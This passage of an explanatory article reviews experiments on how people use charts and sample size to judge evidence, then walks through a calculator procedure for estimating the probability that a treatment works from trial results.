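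The similar group improved people's answers about what would happen if a variable changed. The type of display accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Participants took an average of 232 seconds per question with the similar group, compared with 131 with the single chart. On simpler predictions, the three displays did not differ reliably overall.

The benefit came from a fairer comparison, which matters most when there is confounding. The experiment did not test whether people noticed how many cases each chart contained. Matching could even cause neglecting sample size to do more harm, because it removes dissimilar cases and leaves a smaller group that looks just as convincing.

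Kale and colleagues propose a display that would show the data next to what each causal model predicts, so that readers no longer have to imagine the predictions. They did not test it, but the drug trials show how it could work. If the drug did nothing and 45 per cent of people fell ill in both groups, 95 per cent of simulated trials with ten people per group would show a gap of less than about 44 percentage points. With a thousand per group, the limit would be about 4.4 points. A gap of 30 points would fall within the range of simulated results for the small trials and far outside the range for the large ones, so readers could see the effect of sample size without having to work it out.

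An experiment by Morey and Hoekstra, described by Bishop and colleagues, gives this idea some indirect support. Scientists judged which of two groups of elves could make more toys. They could not see the sample size, but they could call up results from random shuffles of the data, in which there was no real difference. Of the 136 people for whom the groups were equal, 86 per cent said so. When the difference was 0.3 standard deviations, about 80 per cent answered correctly. People can evidently use examples of what chance produces, but this does not show that they would then report beliefs close to the benchmark.

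### Showing readers the answer

If people fall short because they can't do the calculation, software could do it for them. *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (Kim, Kayongo and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 4,800 people. Two thirds of them first gave a best guess and a range for either the percentage of assisted living residents who have dementia or the percentage of Americans who hold a certain view on abortion. They then saw survey results from 158 or 5,208 people and stated their belief again.

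Some participants saw only the survey's estimate, with or without a shaded band of uncertainty. Others also saw a sentence comparing the survey with their starting belief. For example, someone whose first answer was worth 10 observations might read that the survey of 158 contained about 16 times as much information. Another group saw a chart of what they should now believe, calculated from their starting belief by Bayes' rule.

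With the survey of 158, both kinds of help brought beliefs closer to the benchmark than the shaded band did, by 0.27 to 0.35 standard deviations. At that size of effect, a randomly chosen person with help would be closer to the benchmark than one without it about 57 to 59 times in 100. With the survey of 5,208, only the chart helped, and only for dementia, by 0.21 standard deviations.

The improvement was mainly in where people centred their beliefs. Neither kind of help clearly brought their certainty closer to the benchmark, though certainty is the part of a belief that should depend most on sample size. Most participants stayed too uncertain, even when they had the correct answer in front of them, and they were further from the benchmark for the larger survey.

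Distrust might explain that, but poor arithmetic skills can't. Participants thought the abortion figures, which came from a media outlet, were somewhat more likely to have been manipulated, and the chart did not help with the large version of that survey. The answer format may also have contributed. After 5,208 responses, the correct 95 per cent range for dementia was less than three percentage points wide, and participants had to set it by dragging handles along a scale from 0 to 100.

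Stating a belief before seeing the data takes little effort and seemed to help. As a group, people who did this ended up closer to the benchmark than people who did not. The comparison is rough because Kim and colleagues had to assign a common prior to everyone who had not stated one.

### A procedure for reading a trial

A reader can do the main steps with a calculator. Suppose 180 of 500 untreated people (36 per cent) and 144 of 500 treated people (28.8 per cent) fall ill.

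1. **Write down what each hypothesis predicts.** If the treatment does nothing, both groups share the overall rate, 32.4 per cent, and the gap between them should be close to zero. Its standard error is √(2 × 0.324 × 0.676 / 500), or about 3 percentage points. If the treatment works, the gap could be anything from 0 to 36 points, since it cannot prevent more illness than there is.

2. **Approximate the support.** Divide the observed gap by its standard error, square the result and halve it. Then subtract a penalty for the range of effects that the treatment hypothesis allows:

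   support ≈ ½ (gap / standard error)² − log [possible range / (2.5 × standard error)]

Here the result is 2.96 − 1.58, or about 1.4, which gives odds of e^1.4, or about 4 to 1. For a cause that produces an effect, the possible range is 100 per cent minus the rate without the cause. A gap close to zero requires subtracting another 0.7. The formula is crude for groups of about ten.

3. **Allow for what was known before.** Multiply the odds by the prior odds. At even odds, the probability that this treatment works is 80 per cent.

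4. **Cap the result.** Let r be the chance that a flaw in the study would have produced the same pattern if the treatment did nothing. As before, the likelihood ratio B then becomes 1 / (r + (1 − r)/B), which can never exceed 1/r. This adjustment comes before multiplying by the prior odds.

The same percentages in three sizes of trial give these results, with even prior odds:

| People in the trial | Gap in standard errors | Approximate support | Probability it works | With a 5% chance of a flaw |
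|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2 | −0.15 | 46% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 80% | 78% |
| 4,000 | 4.9 | 9.6 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The prior can matter more than any of this. If only one in ten treatments of this kind works, the largest trial with the 5 per cent cap gives a probability of 69 per cent rather than 95 per cent.

The last step is to compare the probability that the treatment works with the threshold for acting. This treatment appears to prevent about 7 illnesses per hundred people. If its side effects do as much harm as 6 illnesses per hundred, it is worth adopting only if the probability that it works is above about 83 per cent. With even prior odds and a 5 per cent chance that the trial is flawed, a reader should wait after a trial of 1,000 people but adopt the treatment after one of 4,000.
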